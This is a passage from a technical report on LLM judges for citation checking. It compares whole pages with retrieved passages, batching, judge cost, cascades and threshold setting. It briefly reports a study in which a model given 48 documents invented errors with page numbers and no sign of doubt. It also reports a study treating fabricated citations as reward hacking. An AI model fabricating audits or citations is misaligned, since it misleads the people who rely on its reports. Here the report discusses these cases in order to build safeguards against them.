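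Trivedy and colleagues found that, for the same model, judging the whole rubric at once cost about a tenth as much as judging each criterion separately. Leung and colleagues cite the study for a tenfold saving from batching and cheaper judges together, but it attributes about that much to batching alone. Trivedy and colleagues report a further saving of 60 to 1,000 times from using DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open model, instead of leading models.

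Every model agreed less with the reference when it judged the whole rubric at once. DeepSeek became more lenient. Its false-pass rate, which measures how often a judge passed a criterion that Opus had failed, rose from 10.7% to 15.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 became stricter, with its false-pass rate falling from 48.4% to 34.7%. Its overall agreement also fell, so it must have wrongly failed more criteria.

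Trivedy and colleagues then revised DeepSeek's prompt, telling it to check each part of a criterion separately and be cautious when the evidence was unclear. This reduced its false-pass rate to 9.5% for single criteria and 14.2% for whole rubrics. They based the revision on disagreements from the same experiment, so the gain may be smaller on new tasks. Even GPT-5.5 agreed with Opus only 95.7% of the time, which suggests that some disagreements concern criteria open to interpretation.

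A tenfold saving is unlikely in citation checking. All 59 criteria in a typical legal task concern the same piece of work, so one reading replaces 59. In the cost example, one reading replaces only three, so input text falls by at most a factor of three unless the reports share pages. But judging three claims together probably affects the verdicts less than judging 59 together.

Other systems also judge long lists of criteria together. RewardKit, a checking tool described in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), judges a full rubric in one session, while the paper's own tool, Gandalf, uses two. One of the test sets has 24 tasks and 2,464 criteria, which works out to about 50 criteria per Gandalf session.

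*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) checks every item of a rubric in a single pass during reinforcement learning, using an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter model. Developers could train a small claim checker in the same way to read a page and return verdicts on a list of claims. MiniCheck judges one claim at a time, so it has to process a page again for each claim that cites it.

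## How much accuracy is lost by reading less and batching more

Retrieval and claim batching both reduce the compute needed to check claims, but either could change the verdicts. The best evidence comes from experiments that vary one of them and keep the claims and judge the same. Few such experiments exist, and most are small.

### Whole pages and passages with the same judge

Han and colleagues ran the most direct comparison when they designed the citation check for DEER. GPT-5-mini, at low reasoning effort, judged the same claims from research reports in five ways. It read either the full cited sources or only the most relevant passages, and judged claims either one at a time or in groups of up to 10 or 20 that cited the same URL. Two people had labeled 82 of the claims as supported and 5 as unsupported.

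The results are F1 scores, which combine both kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × correct acceptances / (2 × correct acceptances + false acceptances + false rejections)

The paper doesn't give error counts, but with 82 supported and 5 unsupported claims, only one combination of error counts fits each score. The last two columns of the table show these calculated counts.

| Text read | Claims per call | Cost per 1,000 claims | F1 | False rejections (of 82) | False acceptances (of 5) |
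|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sources | 1 | $12.84 | 87.25 | 17 | 2 |
| Whole sources | up to 10 | $3.65 | 90.91 | 12 | 2 |
| Whole sources | up to 20 | $3.46 | 91.61 | 11 | 2 |
| Passages | up to 10 | $0.95 | 83.10 | 23 | 1 |
| Passages | up to 20 | $0.95 | 87.25 | 17 | 2 |

Using passages instead of full pages raised false rejections from 12 to 23 with groups of up to 10, and from 11 to 17 with groups of up to 20. False rejections are the error to expect when retrieval misses evidence. The increase is also consistent with Godbole and Jia's finding that a 7-billion-parameter checker accepted fewer claims when it was given a document in pieces.

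Some of the difference may be chance, because a judge doesn't always give the same verdict twice. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) ran a checker twice on 293 claims with the same settings. The checker got 151 right in one run and 152 in the other, but 21 claims were right in only one of the two. At that rate, about 6 of the 87 DEER claims would switch between right and wrong from one run to the next, and the total right could differ by up to about five. The 11 extra false rejections with groups of up to 10 are more than chance would explain, but the 6 extra with groups of up to 20 are borderline.

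The experiment had only five unsupported claims, so it provides almost no evidence about false acceptances. A checker that accepted everything would have an F1 of 97.0, higher than all five methods. Grouping cut false rejections from 17 to 11 or 12, but this apparent benefit is hard to interpret for the same reason. The judge may just have become more lenient, as DeepSeek did when Trivedy and colleagues had it judge whole rubrics at once.

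The groups were also much smaller than their limits. Grouping cut the cost by a factor of less than four, and raising the limit from 10 to 20 saved only another 5%. Most sources must therefore have had fewer than ten claims, and the average call probably had about four. The result is encouraging for groups of three or four claims, as in the cost example, but provides little evidence about groups of 20.

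### Did retrieval save 80% without losing accuracy?

Han and colleagues write that retrieval can cut token costs by more than 80% while maintaining or improving accuracy. The costs here imply a similar saving. At GPT-5-mini's price of $0.25 per million input tokens, reading two 1,000-token passages per claim costs $0.50 per 1,000 claims. The other $0.45 of the $0.95 total pays for output and instructions. If output and instructions cost the same when the model reads whole sources in groups of up to 20, the remaining $3.01 pays for about 12,000 source tokens per claim. Reading passages instead therefore cuts source tokens by 83%.

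The statement about accuracy holds only in comparison with judging one claim at a time from whole sources, which had the same F1 at 13.5 times the cost. That comparison changes both how much text is read and how many claims are judged together. When the group limit stayed the same, retrieval lowered F1 by 4.4 points for groups of up to 20 claims and by 7.8 points for groups of up to 10. Elsewhere, the researchers describe a "modest reduction in F1", which fits their results better.

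The saving also depends on DEER's long sources. When the judge checked claims one at a time, it read about 50,000 tokens per claim by the same calculation, which is five times the page length in the cost example. With pages of 10,000 tokens and three claims per call, checking against whole pages would cost about $1.28 per 1,000 claims, compared with $0.95 for passages. Over the example's 36.9 million checks, whole pages would cost $47,000 and passages $35,000, so a developer who uses a judge this cheap on ordinary pages saves little by retrieving passages.

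### The full DEER grid

Han and colleagues also tested 18 versions of the check that used passages. They varied the maximum number of claims per call, the reasoning effort, the number of passages and the search method, which was either OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large or BM25. BM25 is an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the claim and gives rare words more weight.

They ran each version on the original 87 claims and on a larger set with altered claims. To make the altered claims, they reversed the meaning of supported claims or changed a number in them, and people confirmed that the results were false or unsupported. The table lists the versions from cheapest to most expensive, with accuracy in percent.

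| Claims per call (up to) | Effort | Search | Passages | Cost per 1,000 claims | Original set | Altered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | low | BM25 | 4 | $0.91 | 79.3 | 87.4 |
| 20 (chosen) | low | OpenAI | 2 | $0.95 | 77.0 | 88.5 |
| 20 | low | BM25 | 2 | $1.02 | 73.6 | 90.1 |
| 10 | low | OpenAI | 4 | $1.03 | 78.2 | 89.0 |
| 20 | low | OpenAI | 4 | $1.28 | 79.3 | 89.6 |
| 20 | low | BM25 | 4 | $1.30 | 81.6 | 89.0 |
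| 20 | medium | OpenAI | 2 | $1.43 | 73.6 | 87.9 |
| 20 | medium | BM25 | 2 | $1.57 | 74.7 | 86.8 |
| 10 | medium | OpenAI | 4 | $1.62 | 73.6 | 87.9 |
| 20 | medium | OpenAI | 4 | $1.71 | 74.7 | 88.5 |
| 10 | medium | BM25 | 4 | $1.75 | 73.6 | 87.4 |
| 20 | medium | BM25 | 4 | $1.79 | 79.3 | 88.5 |
| 20 | high | BM25 | 2 | $3.08 | 79.3 | 88.5 |
| 20 | high | OpenAI | 4 | $3.31 | 75.9 | 88.5 |
| 20 | high | OpenAI | 2 | $3.34 | 77.0 | 85.7 |
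| 20 | high | BM25 | 4 | $3.38 | 79.3 | 89.6 |
| 10 | high | BM25 | 4 | $3.61 | 77.0 | 87.4 |
| 10 | high | OpenAI | 4 | $3.67 | 78.2 | 88.5 |

The researchers chose the version at $0.95. The version at $1.30 got four more of the original claims right and one more in the altered set, but it would add about $13,000 to the whole run in the cost example. The version at $0.91 got two more of the original claims right, but two fewer in the altered set. Each original claim counts for 1.1 percentage points, so many of the differences in the table amount to one or two claims.

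Averages over matching versions are more reliable than single rows. With groups of up to 20, going from two passages to four raised average accuracy from 75.9% to 78.4% on the original set and from 87.9% to 88.9% on the altered set. With four passages, raising the group limit from 10 to 20 improved the average by 1.7 points on the original set and 1.0 point on the altered set. More reasoning did not improve accuracy. The average on the original set was 78.2% with low effort, 74.9% with medium and 77.8% with high, although high effort cost about three times as much as low.

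BM25 averaged about one point more than OpenAI's embeddings on the original claims, which is too little to matter. The choice of search method mattered much more in *CLAIMGATE* (2026), a system that checks spoken legal and clinical claims. Replacing its usual search with BM25 lowered accuracy by 14 points, probably because spoken claims share fewer words with a legal text than a report shares with its source. The full system got about 28 of 141 claims wrong, 13 of them after a retrieval miss.

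Accuracy and F1 scores on the altered set imply that the judge correctly rejected between 91 and 94 unsupported claims in every version. False acceptances therefore varied little, and the differences between versions come mainly from supported claims that the judge rejected.

However, these unsupported claims were probably easy to catch. If a report says Harwick generated 51 gigawatt-hours and the page says 41, the sentences are otherwise alike, so retrieval will probably find the right passage. The altered claims don't test whether a judge misses a qualification at the bottom of the page. Han and colleagues also report no results for whole sources on this set, so we can't tell from it whether using passages increases false acceptances.

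### Passage length, similarity threshold and number of passages

Zhan and colleagues tested some of these settings for DeepHalluBench, mostly on FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia. They varied passage length from 1 to 20 sentences. Accuracy was lower with passages of fewer than five sentences, leveled off after 13, and peaked at 94.3% with 15. Longer passages did slightly worse, which may be noise. The lower accuracy with very short passages fits the expectation that they separate evidence from its context.

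They then varied the similarity score that a passage needs to stay in the search, with everything else fixed.

| Minimum similarity | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on FEVER (%) | 94.3 | 95.2 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 80.3 |

Setting the threshold too high hurt accuracy much more than setting it too low, because the reranker can remove irrelevant passages that a low threshold lets in but can't recover evidence that a high one discards. The overall FEVER result of 95.2% is the best score in this table, so the same settings would probably score slightly lower on new claims.

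The number of passages, K, stayed at five throughout. The paper lists K among the settings its appendix validates, but the appendix only says that five is a common choice and that the benchmark runs used it. DEER's comparison of two and four passages is therefore better evidence of how K affects accuracy, despite its small sample.

Zhan and colleagues also tested the small classifier, which accepts a claim without consulting a language model when it is more than 99% confident. It settled about 40% of the claims in samples from FEVER and SciFact-Open. The combined system scored 94.0% on 659 FEVER claims, compared with 93.3% for the language model alone, and 86.2% on 279 SciFact-Open claims, compared with 85.9%. When the classifier was this confident, it was right 98.5% of the time on FEVER but only 90.1% on SciFact-Open. Judging by the classifier's name, its training data included FEVER, so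 the SciFact-Open figure is probably a better guide to its accuracy on new text.

The full pipeline's 95.2% on FEVER and 87.3% on SciFact-Open are hard to apply to web pages, partly because the benchmark texts are cleaner. In *Fact or Fiction?*, Opsahl (2024) also notes earlier findings that the wording of FEVER claims often gives away the answer, so a model can do well without evidence. A language model may also remember the relevant facts from Wikipedia. On SciFact-Open, a 15-sentence passage can usually hold a whole scientific abstract, so splitting the text into passages rarely separates related facts, though it can on a long web page.

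The benchmarks are harder than citation checking in one respect, because the pipeline has to search all of Wikipedia or 2,064 abstracts. But they barely measure a citation checker's main difficulty, which is finding all the relevant parts of one page. Zhan and colleagues did not compare their passages with whole documents either.

### Judging claims together

*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested batching on a larger scale, with the whole paper in the prompt. The test used 6,466 comments from peer reviews of language-processing papers, and 308 of those comments misstated the paper. The median paper had 8,500 tokens, close to the page length in the cost example. GPT-5.5 estimated the probability that each comment was correct. Each call covered either one comment or all the comments in a review, which the reported timings suggest was about 17.

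They also tested their own system, PremiseCheck. A language model first rewrites each comment as about three explicit statements, without seeing the paper. A decision model then checks each statement against the paper and scores it, and the comment gets the lowest of these scores.

The table reports AUROC, the percent chance that a randomly chosen incorrect comment scores lower than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 50. Costs are relative to GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning and one comment per call.

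| System | AUROC, one comment per call | AUROC, whole review | Cost, one comment per call | Cost, whole review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 63.2 | 64.9 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 49.3 | 67.8 | 50% | 8% |
| PremiseCheck, no reasoning | 65.7 | 69.0 | 25% | 20% |

Batching made none of the three less accurate. The gain for GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.2 to +3.5. Without reasoning, the gain was 18.5 points. Batching may have helped because a short comment is hard to understand alone, and the rest of the review shows what it refers to. Claims in a report can have the same problem, as with "this dramatic increase" in DEER's example about solar cells.

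In the batched version of PremiseCheck in the table, the language model rewrote all the comments together, but the decision model still checked each statement separately. When the decision model checked up to eight statements in one reading, AUROC dropped from 69.0 to 68.4 and the cost fell to 14.5%. This suggests that decision models can also judge several claims at once with little loss of accuracy.

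AUROC measures how well a system ranks comments, but a citation reward needs accept-or-reject verdicts. Song and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 was little better than random at choosing the 5% of comments most likely to be wrong, whether it judged them separately or together. The 5% that PremiseCheck chose contained two to three times as many errors as a random choice would. Batching therefore improved GPT-5.5's overall ranking without making it useful for flagging a few errors. Peer-review errors are unusually hard to detect because each is something a reviewer misread or overlooked.

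Overall accuracy can stay the same while many individual verdicts change. *Judged in Company* (2026) tested five open models on judging harm, grading answers and assigning star ratings. Regrouping the items changed the verdicts 1.6 to 2.9 times as much as rewording the instructions did. The same claim about Harwick might therefore pass in one group and fail in another. None of these tasks involved checking a claim against a page. The effect may be smaller there because the page's text should settle more cases.

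The length of the list may matter less than what is in it. Opsahl gave GPT-4o the same 100 claims in lists of 25, 50 and 100, and it got 73.7%, 76.3% and 73.0% right, averaged over three runs. Longer lists did not clearly hurt accuracy, but the model had no documents to read, and Opsahl did not test claims one at a time. When the prompt asked only for true or false, the model often returned too many or too few answers. Asking for a short explanation of each answer fixed this.

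Batching can also lose claims before the checker sees them. Han and colleagues had GPT-5-mini extract claims from a report in groups of sentences, with the full report as context. It found 92.2% of human-marked claims with groups of 10 sentences and 90.7% with groups of 20, which cost over a third less. This loss is small compared with that of VeriFastScore, which left out claims in 29% of the responses that Rajendhran and colleagues reviewed. When a batched answer left out comments, Song and colleagues asked for them once more, and none were missing after that.

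### Several documents in one call

An experiment with several documents per call appears to show a sudden collapse in accuracy. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, a reversed meaning and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir". They asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

| Documents | How the model received them | Errors found |
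|---|---|---|
| 2 | One at a time | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| 10 | One batch of 7 and one of 3 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| 48 | Six batches of 8 | 4 of 144 (2.8%) |

Given 48 documents, the model invented errors such as "telepathic squirrel", gave page numbers and explanations for them, and did not report any difficulty. Parekh and colleagues conclude that detection was serviceable at 1 to 10 documents and collapsed at 48.

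The researchers gave the model web addresses and left it to fetch the papers, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether it was overloaded or failed to retrieve them. The number of documents per batch is an unlikely explanation, because the model found 15 of 21 errors in a batch of seven but failed almost completely in batches of eight. A retrieval problem is more plausible. The researchers also ran each condition only once, on a free version of the model.

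The experiment is therefore weak evidence against batching when the prompt contains the page text. But it shows that a model can produce a convincing check of documents it may never have read. A citation checker can guard against this by fetching the page, putting its text in the prompt, and requiring the model to quote the page for each claim it accepts. A program can then search the page for the quotation.

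### An experiment that would settle the matter

DEER's comparison of whole sources with passages should be repeated with many more unsupported claims. These should be errors that a report writer made, because errors planted by changing a number or reversing a meaning are easier to catch. Some claims should depend on tables, some on qualifications and some on distant parts of a page. Each page should have at least ten claims, and every method should use the same saved copy of the page's text.

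To measure the loss, one judge would check all the claims against whole pages and against retrieved passages, with 1, 3 and 10 claims per call. Running each condition twice would show how much its verdicts vary between identical runs, and regrouping the claims would show how much a verdict depends on the other claims in the call. The results should give false acceptances and false rejections separately, for both short and long pages.

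If two methods disagree on 10% of unsupported claims, the experiment would need about 870 unsupported claims to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point difference in their false acceptance rates. DEER had five unsupported claims. With 870 supported claims as well and 10,000 tokens per page, running all six conditions once with GPT-6 Astra would cost about $350 for input text. That is less than half the cost of one training step in which the model reads a whole page for every claim. Most of the experiment's cost would be paying people to label the claims.

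## Whether an expensive judge is worth its price

In the cost example, reading every cited page in full costs $3.69 million with GPT-6 Astra and $111,000 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The higher price is worth paying only if the stronger model makes fewer errors or less harmful ones. Researchers disagree on whether it does. Cheap judges often score about as well as expensive ones in tests on ordinary claims, but larger models do better on claims that need close reading. For example, OpenAI's o1 beat a 7-billion-parameter checker by about 15 points on claims about tables.

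### Eight judges on the same citations

The most direct test for citation checking is the July 2026 benchmark by Leung and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers. They generated one long report on 25 topics, from Amtrak to Bhutanese music, and planted errors in about 60% of its cited claims. The errors included wrong dates, reversed causes and links to real pages on the wrong topic. The report yielded 624 pairs of a claim and its cited page. Six language models labeled each pair, and a person reviewed every label and settled the models' disagreements.

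Eight judges then decided whether each page supported its claim. The paper's text gives only two of the judges' false rejection rates, but the other error rates follow from the published F1 scores, a second agreement statistic and the number of supported claims. Costs are relative to the cheapest judge.

| Judge | Relative cost | F1 | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Balanced accuracy |
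|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.649 | 2.4% | 47.0% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.724 | 9.6% | 19.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.710 | 4.9% | 33.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.671 | 13.9% | 18.3% | 83.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.708 | 10.4% | 20.0% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.670 | 2.0% | 45.2% | 76.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.726 | 2.6% | 36.5% | 80.5% |
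| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.750 | 2.9% | 32.2% | 82.4% |

Price predicts F1 poorly here. Opus has the highest score, but Flash Lite comes within 0.03 of it at about 1/27 of the cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro costs eight times as much as Flash Lite but has a lower F1.

The 95% intervals for all eight F1 scores overlap. The interval for GPT-OSS-120B is 0.56 to 0.72, and the one for Opus is 0.68 to 0.82. Leung and colleagues call the judges statistically indistinguishable on factual support, but this doesn't show that they are equally good. The intervals are wide because the report has only 115 supported claims, so the test could easily miss a difference of several points.

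Checking for overlap is also a weaker way to compare two judges than calculating an interval for the difference between their scores. If the scores of Opus and GPT-OSS-120B varied independently, the interval for their difference of 0.10 would run from just below zero to 0.21. But both judged the same claims, and a claim that is hard for one is often hard for the other. With a correlation of 0.4 between their scores, the interval would run from 0.02 to 0.18, and Opus would be measurably better. The paper doesn't report such a test. To show that two judges are equally good, researchers would have to decide how large a difference matters and then show that every difference in the interval is smaller.

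Some differences in the table are too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.4-mini accepted 71 of the 509 unsupported claims and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 10, although their F1 scores are almost identical.

### How the mix of claims changes the ranking

Only 18.4% of the benchmark's claims are supported, compared with 39% to 77% in real reports from the leading developers' models. F1 depends heavily on the share of supported claims because it doesn't count correct rejections. When most claims are unsupported, a lenient judge wrongly accepts many of them, which lowers its F1.

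Suppose instead that the pages support 27 of a report's 36 claims, and that each judge keeps the error rates in the table. Opus would wrongly reject about 8.7 claims and wrongly accept 0.3, while Flash Lite would wrongly reject 5.2 and wrongly accept 0.9. Opus would drop from first place, with an F1 of about 0.80 compared with 0.88 for both Flash Lite and GPT-5.4-mini.

The error rates may not carry over to real reports. The eight judges together rejected about 86% of the subtlest planted errors, such as partly true claims, and nearly all reversed meanings. Errors that a report writer makes may be harder to catch than planted ones. The benchmark seems to include some of these, because about 250 claims had no planted error, yet at most 115 of them were supported by their page.

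The ranking also changed with difficulty. On the cases that the labeling models had disputed, GPT-5.4-mini had the best F1 for factual support, at 0.780, and Opus scored 0.672. Opus and GPT-5-mini were among the six models that produced the first labels, which may have raised their scores on the full set. Because the benchmark rests on a single report and on labels that began as model verdicts, it is stronger evidence that price doesn't guarantee accuracy than evidence for any particular ranking.

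### Strictness and skill

A judge can have few false acceptances because it accurately identifies which claims a page supports, or because it rejects almost every claim the page doesn't state outright. Researchers can distinguish these cases by comparing how many supported claims different judges reject at the same false acceptance rate.

Four of the eight judges can be compared this way because their false acceptance rates are close, between 2.0% and 2.9%. Opus wrongly rejected 32% of supported claims, Sonnet 37%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 45% and GPT-OSS-120B 47%. Opus, the most expensive judge, does look more skillful here. But Flash Lite and Haiku, which are both more lenient, nearly match each other on both error rates, although Haiku costs five times as much.

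In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and AttrScore, a checker with 3 billion parameters, on 208 scientific claims that people had labeled. GPT-4o was stricter but no better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. At its normal setting, GPT-4o accepted only 46% of the supported claims and rejected 92% of the unsupported ones, while AttrScore accepted 90% and rejected 54%. These rates depend on the score required to accept a claim, so the researchers also compared the scores themselves. When they picked one supported and one unsupported claim at random, AttrScore gave the supported claim the higher score 88% of the time and GPT-4o did so 87% of the time.

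GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the texts were short, so current models may differ more on web pages. The result still matters for choosing a judge, because a developer who wants fewer false acceptances can often get them from a cheap checker by requiring a higher score, though this also causes more false rejections. If a judge returns only a 1 or a 0, the developer has no threshold to raise and must rewrite the judge's instructions and test them again.

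### A decision model against GPT-6 Astra

Do Rosario and Atef compared two judges with a larger price gap, and their expensive judge was more recent. They gave 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, 45 from each of its 11 datasets, to GPT-6 Astra and to the decision model jev-1.13.0. Both researchers work at CustomGPT.ai, whose product includes claim checking, so the company has an interest in cheap checkers, although it pays both model providers as an ordinary customer. The researchers released their prompts and predictions.

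| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 73.27% | 73.83% |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 46 of 198 (23.2%) | 28 of 198 (14.1%) |
| Supported claims rejected | 54 of 297 (18.2%) | 79 of 297 (26.6%) |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.048 | $8.93 |

The number of false rejections can be calculated from the published totals. Balanced accuracy is averaged over the 11 datasets, so it differs from the value calculated from pooled error counts. Astra costs 187 times as much as Jev, and the 95% interval for the difference in balanced accuracy runs from 5.6 points in Astra's favor to 4.5 points in Jev's, so either model could be several points better.

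A small change to the prompt was enough to move Astra from just behind Jev to just ahead. Originally, only Jev's instructions mentioned wrong names as a reason to reject a claim. Adding this to Astra's prompt flipped 9 of its 495 verdicts and raised its balanced accuracy from 73.06% to 73.83%. Two runs of Jev on the same claims also differed by 0.8 points.

The evidence for a difference in false acceptances is much stronger. Jev accepted 22 unsupported claims that Astra rejected, while Astra accepted 4 that Jev rejected, and a split that uneven would rarely occur by chance. But Astra also rejected 25 more supported claims than Jev. In a report with 27 supported and 9 unsupported claims, switching from Jev to Astra would prevent about 0.8 false acceptances and add about 2.3 false rejections. Astra is the better judge for such a report only if a false acceptance does at least 2.8 times as much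 harm as a false rejection, which depends on how each error affects training.

The texts in this test were short. Astra's prompts averaged 843 tokens including the instructions, and the longest had about 12,400. The results are weak evidence about pages of 10,000 tokens, where the two models may differ more, but the price gap would remain. At the rate Do Rosario and Atef paid, having Jev read a whole page for every claim in the cost example would cost about $15,500 over the run.

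### Where a stronger model helps

The clearest evidence for paying more comes from legal citations. *Is this Citation on Point?* tested 14 models on citations that pointed either to the wrong case or to the wrong page of the right case. The models caught 93% to 100% of the wrong cases. When the text came from a court opinion, they caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages, often accepting a citation because the page was on the right topic. Larger models and longer reasoning narrowed the gap, but GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort still missed 40% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 18% in legal briefs.

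A report that cites the right website for a detail the site doesn't contain poses a similar problem. A developer whose report writer often makes this error has more reason to pay for a strong judge than one whose writer mostly miscopies figures. The instructions matter too, because telling models to verify the cited page made them catch more wrong citations but also reject more good ones.

Raising Astra's effort setting from low to high barely changed its balanced accuracy, from 73.83% to 74.11%, but increased the cost from $8.93 to $10.70 per 1,000 claims. This is weak evidence that reasoning doesn't help, because the prompt asked for a one-word answer and told the model not to reason in its output. Even at high effort, the median number of internal reasoning tokens was only 21.

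### Using both judges

If a cheap checker handles most claims well, a developer can pay for the expensive judge only on the rest. A cascade does this by letting the cheap checker settle the claims it is confident about and passing the others on, or escalating them. The average cost is:

cost per claim = cheap checker's price + share escalated × expensive judge's price

In DeepHalluBench, Zhan and colleagues check claims first with a small classifier and then with a language model. The classifier accepts claims when it is over 99% confident that a passage supports them, which settles about 40% of all claims. The language model judges the rest, including those the classifier would confidently reject.

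The high threshold matters because, on FEVER claims, the classifier was right only 86% of the time when its confidence was between 95% and 99%, and 68% of the time when it was between 90% and 95%. Even above 99%, about a tenth of its verdicts on SciFact-Open were wrong. Because this cascade lets the classifier decide alone only when it accepts a claim, those errors would all be false acceptances that the language model never checks. The language model might not have caught many of them, since it scored slightly lower alone than the cascade did.

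Do Rosario and Atef used stored verdicts from Jev and Astra to simulate a cascade. Jev returns the probability *p* that a claim is supported, and the cascade uses the larger of *p* and 1 − *p* as Jev's confidence. With a confidence threshold of 0.80, for example, Jev decides claims for which *p* is at least 0.80 or at most 0.20, and Astra judges the rest.

| Method | Claims judged by Astra | Balanced accuracy | False acceptance rate | Cost per 1,000 claims |
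|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | none | 73.27% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Cascade | 29.9% | 74.10% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| Random escalation | 30.9% | 73.36% | about 20.4% | $2.81 |
| Astra alone | all | 73.83% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Escalating exactly Jev's errors | 20.2% | 82.91% | 12.1% | $1.60 |

The cascade costs a third as much as Astra alone, with no measurable loss of balanced accuracy. But sending a random 30.9% of claims to Astra did about as well, so most of the saving comes from using Astra less often. Choosing claims by confidence beat random choice at all six escalation rates tested, by 0.65 to 2.51 points, but the sample was too small to show that the advantage is real. The false acceptance rate for random escalation is an average of the two models' rates, weighted by the share of claims each would judge.

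The cascade looks less attractive when compared with Jev alone. It costs 61 times as much and gains 0.83 points, with an interval from −3.4 to +4.9. It also lowers false acceptances by 4 points, but this improvement failed one of the two statistical tests the researchers required.

The last row, which needs the right answers in advance, shows how much better a cascade could do if Jev's wrong verdicts could be identified. Jev's probability correctly ranks a random pair of supported and unsupported claims 87% of the time, but a random pair of right and wrong verdicts only 72% of the time. Of the claims that Jev gave about a 5% chance of being supported, 29% were supported.

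The cost formula gives $0.048 + 0.309 × $8.93 = $2.81 for the random row, which matches the reported cost exactly. For the cascade it gives $2.72, less than the reported $2.92, probably because Jev was less sure about claims with longer texts, which cost more to escalate. This effect could be larger with web pages of very different lengths.

Cascades also save a smaller share of the cost when claims are batched. In the cost example, escalating 30% of claims one at a time would cost about $1.12 million with Jev and Astra. If the program batches the escalated claims by page, Astra has to read every page with at least one doubtful claim. With three claims per page and doubtful claims spread at random, that is 66% of the pages (1 − 0.7³). The total is then about $820,000, compared with $1.23 million for having Astra judge every claim in batches. The cascade therefore saves a third of the cost,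 instead of the 70% it saves without batching.

### Choosing the threshold

A developer who tries several thresholds and reports the best result will overstate how well the cascade works. When Do Rosario and Atef chose the threshold on the same 495 claims they used for scoring, the cascade reached 75.82% at $1.62 per 1,000 claims. For the more reliable figures in the table, they split the claims into five parts, chose the threshold on four and applied it to the fifth. They rotated the parts so that every claim was judged using a threshold chosen without it, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

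Those 1,000 choices of threshold show that 495 claims are too few to identify the best threshold reliably. The procedure chose a threshold of 0.80 in 669 cases and the highest available threshold in 253. The lower one sends 17% of claims to Astra and the higher one 65%. At the higher threshold, the cascade cost $6.43 per 1,000 claims and had a false acceptance rate of 13.6%, about the same as Astra's. A developer who cares most about false acceptances would choose the higher threshold, but a procedure that maximizes balanced accuracy usually doesn't.

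Goo and colleagues set the threshold by the share of unsupported claims it must catch. The developer collects *n* claims that people have labeled unsupported, has the checker score each one for support, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To catch at least a share *c* of such claims, the program flags every new claim with a score at or below the one in position *k*:

k = (n + 1) × c, rounded up

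With 99 labeled claims and a target of 90%, *k* is 90. A new unsupported claim of the same kind is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions among the sorted scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of scoring low enough to be flagged. In a cascade, the program would escalate the flagged claims, which limits how many unsupported claims the cheap checker can pass without escalation, however its scores are distributed.

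The guarantee holds only if new claims resemble the labeled ones. Goo and colleagues first set the threshold with passages from elsewhere in the same paper, which are easy to recognize as irrelevant. That threshold caught 90% of further examples of this kind but only 37% of harder ones, in which the passage was on topic without supporting the claim. Setting the threshold with hard examples restores the guarantee, but the program then escalates more claims.

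### The confident errors that remain

A cascade can correct only the errors it escalates. Its false acceptance rate has two parts:

false acceptance rate = share of unsupported claims the cheap checker confidently accepts + share it escalates × judge's false acceptance rate on those

A better expensive judge reduces only the term after the plus sign. When Jev kept the 69.1% of claims on which it was most confident, it accepted 16.8% of the unsupported ones among them. If it kept supported and unsupported claims at the same rate, it would accept about 12% of all unsupported claims (0.691 × 0.168) without sending them to Astra. The cascade's false acceptance rate would then be at least about 12%, even if the expensive judge made no errors.

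A small checker is likely to be confidently wrong when a false claim closely matches the page. If a report gives Harwick's 2022 output as the figure for 2023, the name, number and unit all match, so the checker may accept the claim with 99% confidence and not send it to the expensive judge. A correct paraphrase that shares few words with the page may be accepted with only 70% confidence and sent to the judge, which has little to correct because the checker was already right.

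*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) shows that accepting citations without review can skew a result. The study measured how often open models invent citations, so it checked whether sources exist, not whether they support a claim. A program looked up each citation in databases of papers and court cases and accepted those it found, and a language model with web search reviewed only the rest. The program's acceptances had been reliable on earlier data, but not on this set. After the language model rechecked 6,852 doubtful citations, the share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 30.2% to 33.6%.

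The missed errors were also unevenly spread. For models trained to follow instructions, the recheck raised the estimated share of answers with fabrications from 32% to 34% when the prompt simply asked a question, but from 57% to 74% when it also asked for citations. The average error was small, but the error was large for the answers with the most citations. In training, a cascade could similarly favor some reports over others even if its average error rate looked acceptable.

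Developers can reverse the rule so that the cheap checker settles only the claims it confidently rejects and sends all others to the expensive judge. The only errors the first stage can then add are false rejections. But if pages support three-quarters of claims, most claims still go to the expensive judge, and the cascade saves little.

### Auditing a sample of accepted claims

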